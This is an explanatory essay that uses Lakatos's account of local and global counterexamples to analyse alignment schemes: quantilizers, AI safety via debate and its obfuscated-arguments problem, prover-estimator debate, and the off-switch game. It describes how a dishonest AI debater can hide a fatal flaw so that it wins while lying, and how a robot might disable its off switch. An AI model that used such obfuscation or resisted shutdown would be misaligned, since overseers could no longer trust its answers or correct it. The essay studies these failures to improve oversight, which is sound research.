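# Local and global counterexamples to AI alignment schemes

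## Lakatos's distinction and how it applies to an alignment scheme

An alignment scheme is a proposed way to build, train or oversee an artificial intelligence so that it is safe in some stated respect. Researchers who propose a scheme usually state a guarantee, which says what the scheme will secure and under which conditions. They also argue for the guarantee, sometimes with a theorem and proof and sometimes with a few paragraphs of informal reasoning. Critics then look for counterexamples, which are local if they refute a step of the argument and global if they refute the guarantee itself. Someone who confuses the two may abandon a sound scheme because the first argument for it was flawed, or may keep repairing the argument for a scheme that doesn't work.

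The distinction between local and global counterexamples comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Imre Lakatos (1963) introduced it in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom where a teacher presents a proof and the pupils try to find flaws in it. The dialogue grew out of his Cambridge doctoral thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), it was published as four articles in 1963 and 1964, and as a book in 1976, after his death. Lakatos thought that mathematicians usually start with a guess, prove it badly, find an exception and then form a better guess, and his footnotes cite many eminent people who had done so. He was arguing against the view that mathematics grows by steadily accumulating proved theorems.

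Lakatos was writing about solids. The researchers who proposed and attacked schemes such as AI safety via debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) or attainable utility preservation (an agent is penalized for changing what it is able to achieve) did not use his vocabulary. Calling one of their counterexamples local or global is therefore an interpretation of their work, and some of the cases are debatable.

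### Cauchy's proof

The pupils have noticed that V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler published the observation in the 1750s. The teacher's proof that it holds for every polyhedron goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811 and has three steps.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The edges may bend but nothing tears, so the flat network has as many vertices and edges as before and one face fewer. The formula therefore holds for the polyhedron exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the network. For the cube that is 8 − 12 + 5.
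2. Draw diagonals across the faces until only triangles remain. Each diagonal adds one edge and, by cutting a face in two, one face, so the total stays where it was. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which makes 8 − 17 + 10.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Either one edge disappears along with the triangle, or two edges and a vertex do. In both cases the total is unchanged, and at the end a single triangle is left, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

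Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. Lakatos quotes one, Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that all indecision should have ended in 1811. By 1890, exceptions to the formula had been in print for more than seventy years.

The teacher claims much less for the proof. He proposes to use the word "proof" for a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, called lemmas. One pupil complains that the class is now worse off, with three doubtful statements instead of one. The teacher sees this as the benefit, because critics have more places to look for a mistake.

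### Local and global counterexamples

A pupil called Gamma challenges the third step. The cube's flattened network consists of ten triangles, and Gamma removes one from the middle. This takes away one face but no edges or vertices, so the total drops from 1 to 0, which disproves the claim that every removal follows one of two patterns. The cube itself still has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so its total is still 2. Lakatos's teacher concludes that Gamma has criticised the proof but not the conjecture, which makes the example a local counterexample and not a global one.

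The teacher tries to repair this by adding one word. He now says to remove *boundary* triangles one by one, and he calls this a trifling observation. Gamma refutes this version too, by giving an order for removing eight of the ten triangles. The eighth is on the boundary by the time it is removed, but it is the only link between the last two. Removing it takes away two edges and no vertex, which raises the total from 1 to 2 and leaves two separate triangles.

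The teacher admits he is tempted to say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He thinks that this would be dishonest, so he openly adopts a third version, which says that the triangles can be removed in *some* order that never alters the total. Another pupil, Kappa, sees that this replaces instructions the reader could follow with a claim that a suitable order exists, and gives no way to find it. The claim does not look plausible, but it is true for every polyhedron that passes the first step. A footnote later in the dialogue credits H. Reichardt with the first proof, in 1941. A step that Cauchy had thought trivial therefore went without a justification for 130 years, although the formula was true of the cube throughout.

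The four-colour problem has a similar history. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest, and then, if the neighbours had used all four colours, freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that he could make both. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which each swap is harmless alone but the two together give adjoining countries the same colour. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, though Kempe's method can't be relied on to find the colouring, so the counterexample was only local. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved Kempe's claim in 1976, using a computer and a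 much-extended version of his method.

For those 86 years, though, nobody *knew* that it was true. A local counterexample removes the reason people had for believing the conclusion, without giving them any particular reason to think it false. A mathematician can accept this and treat the claim as an open problem, but an engineer who was about to rely on it is in a worse position.

The second kind of counterexample is both local and global, and the dialogue introduces it with the hollow cube. A pupil called Alpha imagines a solid with a cube-shaped cavity, bounded by two cubes, the smaller sitting inside the larger without touching it. Each cube contributes 2, so the total is 4 instead of 2. The solid also defeats Cauchy's first step, because cutting a face out of either cube leaves something that cannot be stretched flat. Lakatos traces the example to the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier,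 who got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had opaque ones inside them. A solid shaped like a picture frame is also both a local and a global counterexample, since its total is 0 and it cannot be stretched flat either. Such cases count against the conjecture but are fairly easy to learn from, because the step that fails points to the feature of the solid that caused the failure.

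It is also possible for the conclusion to fail while every stated step holds. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, gives an example that Lakatos had taken from the theory of functions. Cauchy claimed, and believed he had proved, that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

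in which every term is a smooth wave. The sum equals φ/2 as long as φ lies strictly between −π and π. At π it is 0, and just beyond π it starts again from −π/2. So the sum is a sawtooth, with a jump at π.

In modern notation the argument runs like this. Write the sum as f = sₙ + rₙ, where sₙ is the total of the first n terms and rₙ is everything after them. Then

f(φ + h) − f(φ) = [sₙ(φ + h) − sₙ(φ)] + rₙ(φ + h) − rₙ(φ).

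The bracket is small when h is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The two remainders are small when n is large, because the series converges at every point. Both statements are true of Abel's series, yet the conclusion is false. The argument also needs a single n that makes the remainder small at φ and at all the points near it. There is no such n near π, because the closer a point is to π, the more terms it takes to make the remainder small. According to Currie, Philipp Seidel found this missing condition, now called uniform convergence, by going back through Cauchy's proof to look for it. A counterexample that is only global is therefore a sign that the argument relies on an unstated premise.

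### Surrender, redefinition and narrowing

Once the conclusion itself has failed, the pupils disagree about what to do. Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes the formula as surely as ten would, so the class should drop it and try something new. His logic is sound, but the teacher objects that he would also throw away the proof, which still explains why the formula works for so many solids.

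Delta rejects the counterexample. He says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Alpha then offers two tetrahedra that share an edge, which form one connected surface for which V − E + F = 3. Delta replies that in a genuine polyhedron exactly two faces meet at each edge. The picture frame meets that condition, so Delta adds a requirement about the cross-sections that a plane must make. Alpha suggests that he simply define a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which the formula holds. The Swiss geometer Ludwig Schläfli actually argued this way in 1852, when he rejected a certain star-shaped solid as not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula.

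Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring, which means defining the counterexample away. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, asks why Delta did not give the stricter definition at the start if he had always meant it. Not every change of definition is a dodge, though. Nobody in the class had defined "polyhedron" before the counterexamples appeared, and it is fair to ask whether a solid with a cavity should count. We can tell that Delta is dodging because his only reason for each new definition is that it excludes the latest counterexample. The words on which alignment guarantees depend, such as "safe", "honest" or "agent", are much vaguer than "polyhedron", so anyone defending an alignment scheme can do the same.

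A pupil called Beta responds more respectably by claiming the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or cavities. Abel made a similar retreat to safe ground when he met exceptions like his own series. Currie reports that he recommended that mathematicians state theorems in analysis only for functions that can be written as power series. Both restrictions avoid the known exceptions, but they also exclude many cases for which the theorem is true, such as the many dented solids that obey Euler's formula. Neither restriction has much to do with the proof, and convexity does not explain why those dented solids obey the formula.

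The teacher prefers a method called lemma-incorporation, which uses the proof to narrow the claim. He finds the step that the counterexample refutes and adds it to the conjecture as a condition. Cauchy's first step works on exactly those polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face, which are called *simple*, so the new claim is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron. The hollow cube and the picture frame are not simple, so they no longer count against it. In a summary of the method reproduced in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), Lakatos calls the refuted step the "guilty lemma" and adds that it may have been hidden until the counterexample turned up.

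The narrowed conjecture also has a counterexample. Alpha puts a small cube on top of a large one. The result can be flattened, so it is simple. But it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, which makes vertices minus edges plus faces 3 instead of 2. This time the second step of the proof fails. The exposed part of the large cube's top is a ring around the base of the small one, and a single line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. The teacher adds another condition, that any diagonal must divide its face in two.

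Gamma then brings in an ordinary cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the total is 1. With its bottom removed, the cylinder can be stretched flat. A diagonal joins two vertices, so the cylinder has no diagonals, and it is vacuously true that all of them divide their faces. Both conditions hold, yet the theorem fails. Alpha first calls the cylinder a joke, then insists that everybody had understood there must be at least one diagonal. Gamma answers that nobody had thought of this until he mentioned the cylinder.

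Whether a counterexample is local, global or both depends on how much of the argument someone has written down. Suppose the class writes down Alpha's premise, so that the theorem now requires every non-triangular face to have at least one diagonal. The same cylinder that was only a global counterexample now violates a stated step, which makes it both local and global. Where an argument is informal, two careful readers may disagree about what its steps were.

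### The parts of an alignment scheme

An alignment scheme has three parts: the procedure, which is what engineers would build or do; the guarantee; and the argument supporting the guarantee. The scheme's designer can answer a counterexample by changing the procedure. Euler's formula has only a guarantee and an argument, so nobody can answer the hollow cube by redesigning the cube.

The quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, is small enough to show the parts at work. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, holds it up as a good example of the genre, because it gives a meaningful guarantee while assuming very little about what a catastrophe would look like. The problem it addresses is that an AI which searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The procedure is to begin with a spread of actions that people already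 tolerate, say those that a human operator might take, with the probabilities with which the operator would take them. The machine ranks these actions by score and then draws one at random from the top tenth. The guarantee is that the expected harm is at most ten times the expected harm of letting the operator act. In symbols, for any measure of harm c that is never negative,

E[c | quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c | operator],

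with q = 1/10 here. The supporting argument is short. Drawing only from a tenth of the probability multiplies the chance of any particular action by ten at most, so each term in the sum that makes up the expected harm grows at most tenfold.

Someone might instead defend the same guarantee by claiming that high-scoring actions are typical of the operator and so no more harmful than usual. A reckless action that the operator chooses once in a thousand times, but that scores very well, would be in the top tenth and refute this claim. The guarantee would still hold, because the machine would choose that action no more than once in a hundred times. Like Gamma's inner triangle, this counterexample is only local, so the proposer should replace the bad argument with the good one and leave everything else unchanged.

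Suppose the machine makes three choices, with a fresh draw for each, and disaster requires the same reckless action all three times. If the operator takes that action once in a hundred times, independently on each occasion, the chance of disaster under the operator is one in a million. The rule lets the machine take it once in ten times, which makes the chance one in a thousand. Handing over the job can therefore raise the expected harm a thousandfold, even though every draw obeys the rule. A proposer who promised an increase of at most tenfold was implicitly assuming that the machine draws only once.

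The proposer could change the procedure so that the machine draws one complete three-step plan from the top tenth of the operator's plans. That restores the factor of ten, but all three actions must be settled in advance. Or the proposer could keep the machine as it is and narrow the guarantee to single decisions, which is honest but may leave a buyer unsure how to use the machine after the first decision. Replying that three choices in a row were never really a "use" of the machine would repeat Delta's move of redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. Narrowing the guarantee can also make it true without making it useful. If the operator has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee still allows the machine a one-in-five chance.

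Alignment researchers have an exercise similar to Lakatos's classroom, in which a Builder proposes a scheme and argues that it is safe, and a Breaker tries to defeat it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used it in its work on eliciting latent knowledge. Demski gives the Breaker two jobs, which are to show by plausible counterexamples that an assumption is too doubtful to rely on, and to find bad outcomes that could happen even if all the assumptions were true. Demski does not mention Lakatos, but the jobs closely match Lakatos's account, since the first turns up local counterexamples and the second turns up hidden premises.

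The analogy with mathematics is looser when an argument involves probability. A single exception refutes a claim about all polyhedra, however strange the exception is, but a Builder may be arguing only that disaster is unlikely. Demski illustrates the difference with coins. If the Builder's argument needs at least one coin to land heads, the possibility that all of them land tails is a serious objection when there are ten coins and a negligible one when there are billions. The Breaker's counterexample therefore has to be plausible, not just possible, and the Builder can answer it by stating an assumption that makes it improbable.

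How well this works in practice is disputed. In the comments on the post, TurnTrout complained that the game encourages people to treat each speculative danger as established and drop the simple approach it seemed to threaten, until they are searching only a small, contorted set of possible solutions. He would rather ask what would make the danger real and run experiments to find out. Demski accepted that a Builder can reply with an experiment, and wondered whether the bias lay in how people play the game rather than in the game itself. He also admitted that he is biased against such evidence, because he does not see how to generalise with much confidence from systems that can be tested today to far more capable ones.

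## AI safety via debate: a refuted step and a narrower theorem

Developers often train AI systems by asking people to rate their output, which only works if the people can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme for work too complicated for people to rate directly. Two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing the game many times. After training, users can ask one of the systems for its answer without holding a debate.

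Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport or the express service, but only has to assess the last point still in dispute. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are good enough, each has picked the strongest available reply at every turn, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

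Irving and colleagues hoped to guarantee that the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth, even about matters far beyond the judge's ability. They based this hope on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

### The theorem and the step it leaves open

They also proved a theorem in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The theorem is about an idealised version of the game in which an algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

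A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only the questions that it can solve in polynomial time. If an AI system can give it one piece of evidence to check, it can settle the questions in the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify. If a second system can respond to the evidence, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every reply y, the judge says yes?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play produces the right answer.

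Counting primes shows how this works. There are 6 primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says 7. The rules require a separate count for each half of the range, so she says 4 for the numbers below 8 and 3 for the rest. Bob points to the upper half, where there are really only 2. Alice splits that half into 8 to 11, with 1 prime, and 12 to 15, with 2, and Bob points to 12 to 15. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to do some easy addition and check that one number. Since every split halves the range, a debate about the primes among the first 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers would take only a thousand splits, whereas the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

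Bob wins because he always knows which half contains the false count. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, he would have to do the counting himself to know this, which he can do because the theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies only. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the case for using debate in practice also requires that an honest debater can find the flaw in a flawed argument.

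The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" did little to test that step. Two agents revealed pixels from a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A small image is easy to search, so an honest agent had no trouble finding useful pixels to reveal.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a project that tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

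Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can establish that such a number is composite without finding its factors, and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Suppose that a dishonest Alice says the number is prime. Bob runs a test and knows that she is wrong. Alice then argues like this:

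1. If the number were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root.
2. There is no such factor below X.
3. There is no such factor from X up to the square root.

She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is as likely to lie below it as above it. The first claim is true and the conclusion follows from the three together, so Bob knows that either the second or the third is false, but he has to say which. If he could do that reliably, he could repeat it on smaller and smaller ranges and factor the number, which he can't do. So he guesses. If he picks the range without the factor, everything Alice says from then on is true, and she wins without knowing where the factor is herself. If he picks the range with the factor, she splits it again. After ten splits, he has about one chance in a thousand of having picked the right range every time.

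The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting any argument that a debater says has a hidden flaw, because Alice can also say she is sure there is a mistake somewhere in Bob's proof that the primality test works. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other insists is wrong somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's argument.

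Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would be a problem, because judges could learn to distrust arguments of this type. But they also gave a recipe that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. To defend either claim, X, the debater picks a new statement B and asserts "if B, then X" and also that X follows from "if B, then X". If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if it isn't. The debater can then defend each new claim in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

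The problem came up in debates about physics questions involving things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers first recruited judges from an online platform, but many were inattentive, so they switched to people who had answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly. At first, dishonest debaters were evasive, or used an ambiguous word and decided later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano dealt with these tactics by changing the rules. For example, debaters had to commit to explicit claims, and an opponent could ask a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate what an ambiguous statement meant.

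Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use it on every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. They showed two honest argument trees that each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of these trees the debaters disagreed very little, at most about 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. This is evidence that obfuscation is a natural tactic for people and not just a theoretical possibility, though they published examples rather than win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

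### Unlimited and limited debaters

None of this refutes the PSPACE theorem, which applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater with that power can always find the flaw, so Bob would factor RSA-2048 and point to the right range. Barnes and Christiano had earlier extended the theorem to a larger class, NEXP, by letting debaters cross-examine each other, again assuming unlimited computing power.

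The step is false for debaters with limited computing power. Whether the guarantee is also false depends on whether it requires soundness (false claims lose), completeness (true claims win), or both. A judge could preserve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many honest ones too. If the judge instead preserved completeness by accepting long arguments in which nobody can point to an error, Alice's argument would also be accepted. The hope was that debate would provide both soundness and completeness for nearly anything that the AI systems knew and could explain in steps that people understand. For limited debaters, obfuscated arguments are therefore a global counterexample as well as a local one, like Lakatos's hollow cube, which is a counterexample to both Euler's formula and the first step of Cauchy's proof.

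Barnes and Christiano also concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where one prover writes a complete proof of polynomial length and a checker that may use random numbers verifies it. This removes most of the point of debating, because the two systems could instead write out their arguments in full and give them to the checker. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified that way. For example, an expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence even when the expert has no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

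### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the rules of debate so that an honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. Its protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, whereas the 2018 method for debating a long simulation worked only if the simulation was deterministic.

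To get this result, they gave up splitting claims into smaller claims. The debaters instead have to write out the entire argument in a form that a human could judge. For example, an AI system that had written some software would have to explain why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, explains that an argument written for humans can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own reasoning is short. The honest debater's task is now feasible in the technical sense, but the guarantee covers only questions whose arguments are short enough to write down.

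If the AI systems have to write out everything anyway, a second system may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols of this kind with a single prover. Like the doubly-efficient debates, these protocols apply to computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that explore only part of an argument. They gave the debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover, and Bob no longer has to find her mistakes. He only has to estimate how likely each of her claims is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

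1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for each one, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. If his new probabilities are inconsistent with it in the direction she named, she gains points from him. If they are inconsistent in the other direction, she loses points.
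4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. The stakes rise from round to round.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the debaters score points according to how far off Bob's probability was.

Suppose Alice tries her argument about RSA-2048 again, this time dividing the candidates up to the square root into ten ranges and claiming that each is free of factors. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. He gives each claim a probability of 90% and makes his later estimates depend on the earlier ones, so that they never allow all ten claims to be true at once. His estimates are therefore consistent with the number being composite. Alice now has to show that he is wrong about a particular range. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she is right and gains 10 points.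 The tenth time she has picked the range with the factor and loses 90, so on average she gains nothing.

The hard part of the paper is proving that Bob can always do something like this. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs not much more computing power than she does and whose probabilities she cannot tell from the truth. The proof constructs him by an optimisation procedure that starts with uninformative estimates and adjusts them wherever Alice could tell the difference. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it only to show that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him, or someone who plays about as well. His size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

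### The stability condition

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose that Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, all of them necessary. Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimates imply that the proof is certain to fail, but they still give each step a 90% chance of being correct. Alice can therefore expose an error of only 10 percentage points by picking any single step.

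Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an honest argument be stable. In their proof, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of Bob's overall probabilities for the subclaims is wrong by at most ε, the probability they imply for the main claim is wrong by at most ρε. The ten-step proof has ρ = 10, because ten errors of 10 points can add up to 100. In an argument with five pieces of evidence, any three of which are enough, Bob can cast doubt on the conclusion only by making at least three pieces fail together. If he is allowed 10 points of doubt about each piece, he has 50 points in total, and each point of doubt about the conclusion uses at least three of them. He can therefore cast at most 50/3, or about 17, points of doubt on the conclusion, so ρ is 5/3.

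The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds in which Alice splits a claim.

- **Completeness.** If Alice can give a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points by being honest, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving Bob more computing power.

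If ρ is 2 and there are four rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/32. An Alice who is right four times out of five can be held to at most 1/40 plus the margin. Training that rewards Alice for points should therefore push her towards correct answers if the margin is small compared with the gap between 1/32 and 1/40.

The first part depends on the rising stakes. If Bob lies about the main claim, he can hide the lie by spreading it over the subclaims, but stability means that his largest error there is at least 1/ρ times as big as before. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ, so shrinking the error doesn't shrink the penalty. When an inconsistency or the human judge finally exposes him, he loses more than he gained from the original lie.

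This repair changes the procedure and narrows the guarantee. Under the old rules Bob had to find the flaw, and now he only has to be sensibly uncertain about where it is. But honest answers are now guaranteed their reward only if they have stable arguments. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a developer who uses the scheme on a question whose honest answer lacks a stable argument may get no useful answer but should not end up rewarding false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the condition is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

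The method they suggest for making arguments stable is an exception. If Alice has many independent pieces of evidence for everything a human would have to judge, she can take a majority vote among them, as in the example with five pieces. But if the pieces all come from the same mistaken source, the vote may give the wrong answer, and the debate will then reward Alice for defending it. In this case safety does depend on the evidence being independent, and the protocol doesn't check that, so someone has to establish it by other means.

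In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an error in the earlier main theorem by redefining stability. Under the old definition, errors in the subclaims could cause an error at most half as large in the main claim. But that definition covered only a Bob whose estimate of each subclaim was nearly right whatever the answers to the earlier ones. Bob can instead say that there is a 10% chance that all five pieces of evidence are false, and that otherwise all of them are true. He is then off by 10 percentage points on each piece and on the conclusion, so the error doesn't shrink. The new definition covers this case too. It lets errors grow between the subclaims and the main claim, but an honest Alice gets a smaller reward as a result.

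The old definition excluded arguments that need every one of their steps, and the new one formally admits them but guarantees them very little reward. With ten steps per split and four rounds of splitting, ρ is 10 and the guaranteed reward is 1/100,000. Checking steps at random would work about as well. The theorem also does not cover questions that an AI system can answer but cannot break down into subclaims it knows how to answer.

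### Barnes's objections

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the result for other alignment researchers. In response, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the result should not much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She considered the 2025 definition of stability a strong requirement because it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020.

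Jacob Pfau, a researcher who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why she was not more impressed, since the theorem shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, and nothing in it ruled out a judge being safe by ignoring both. Barnes seems to be right about this. The proof that a primality test works is the sort of argument that debate was supposed to confirm, and if the proof depends on every step, the new protocol gives Alice very little reward for defending it.

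Barnes wanted a protocol that would recognise when debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 debate, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly check a step in the proof about the primality test, but nothing comparable for checking the claim that some range contains no factors. A judge who could see this difference could trust the proof despite its fragility. Alternatively, obfuscation might be rare in practice because most things that AI systems know have compact, stable arguments. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a system that has learned to translate a language without any examples of translation, but allowed that they might be uncommon. She added that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

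Irving agreed with her assessment. In replies to other commenters, he acknowledged two further premises. One is that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. Irving said that if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob, she would probably find arguments he could not defend against. The other is that the human judge is not systematically biased. If people find good news more believable, for example, then even a complete examination of the argument could lead to the wrong answer, and a debate that imitates such an examination would lead to the same error. Irving considered this a serious problem, partly because people like to be optimistic about whether new safety schemes will work.

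Irving also said in 2025 that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and asking whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not whether they beat some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having AI systems debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

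*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage it. The argument needs four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays about as honest once it is in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The prover-estimator theorem would support only the second claim, and only on questions where the theorem's conditions hold.

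## The off-switch game: a guarantee that fails while its stated assumptions hold

If a training method such as debate goes wrong, developers will want to switch the AI system off, and the system may have a reason to stop them. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee might disable its off switch even without a survival instinct, just because it notices that it can't finish the job while it's off. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

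*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) argues that a robot will have an incentive to keep its off switch rather than disable it if its goal is to give people what they want and it is unsure what that is. When someone reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

### A robot that asks first

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, which may be positive or negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so the two always receive the same payoff. The robot has three options:

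- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human stops the action exactly when U is negative, so the payoff from waiting is whichever is larger, U or 0. That can never be less than U, and it can never be less than 0. The same must hold on average:

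E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the most it can expect without asking. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because acting would sometimes do harm the human would have prevented, and switching off would sometimes forgo a good action.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9, because the human will block the action in the bad case. The robot therefore prefers to wait, even though it is 90% sure that the human will allow the action.

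This works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random half the time, like a faulty fuse, waiting would be worth 3.5 and the robot would do better to disable it. People fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a faulty fuse. If the human makes the right decision with probability p, waiting is worth

0.9 × p × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − p) × 20 = 11p − 2.

Waiting is worth more than 7 only if p is above 9/11, or about 82%. At p = 0.8 it is worth 6.8, so the robot acts without asking.

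Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

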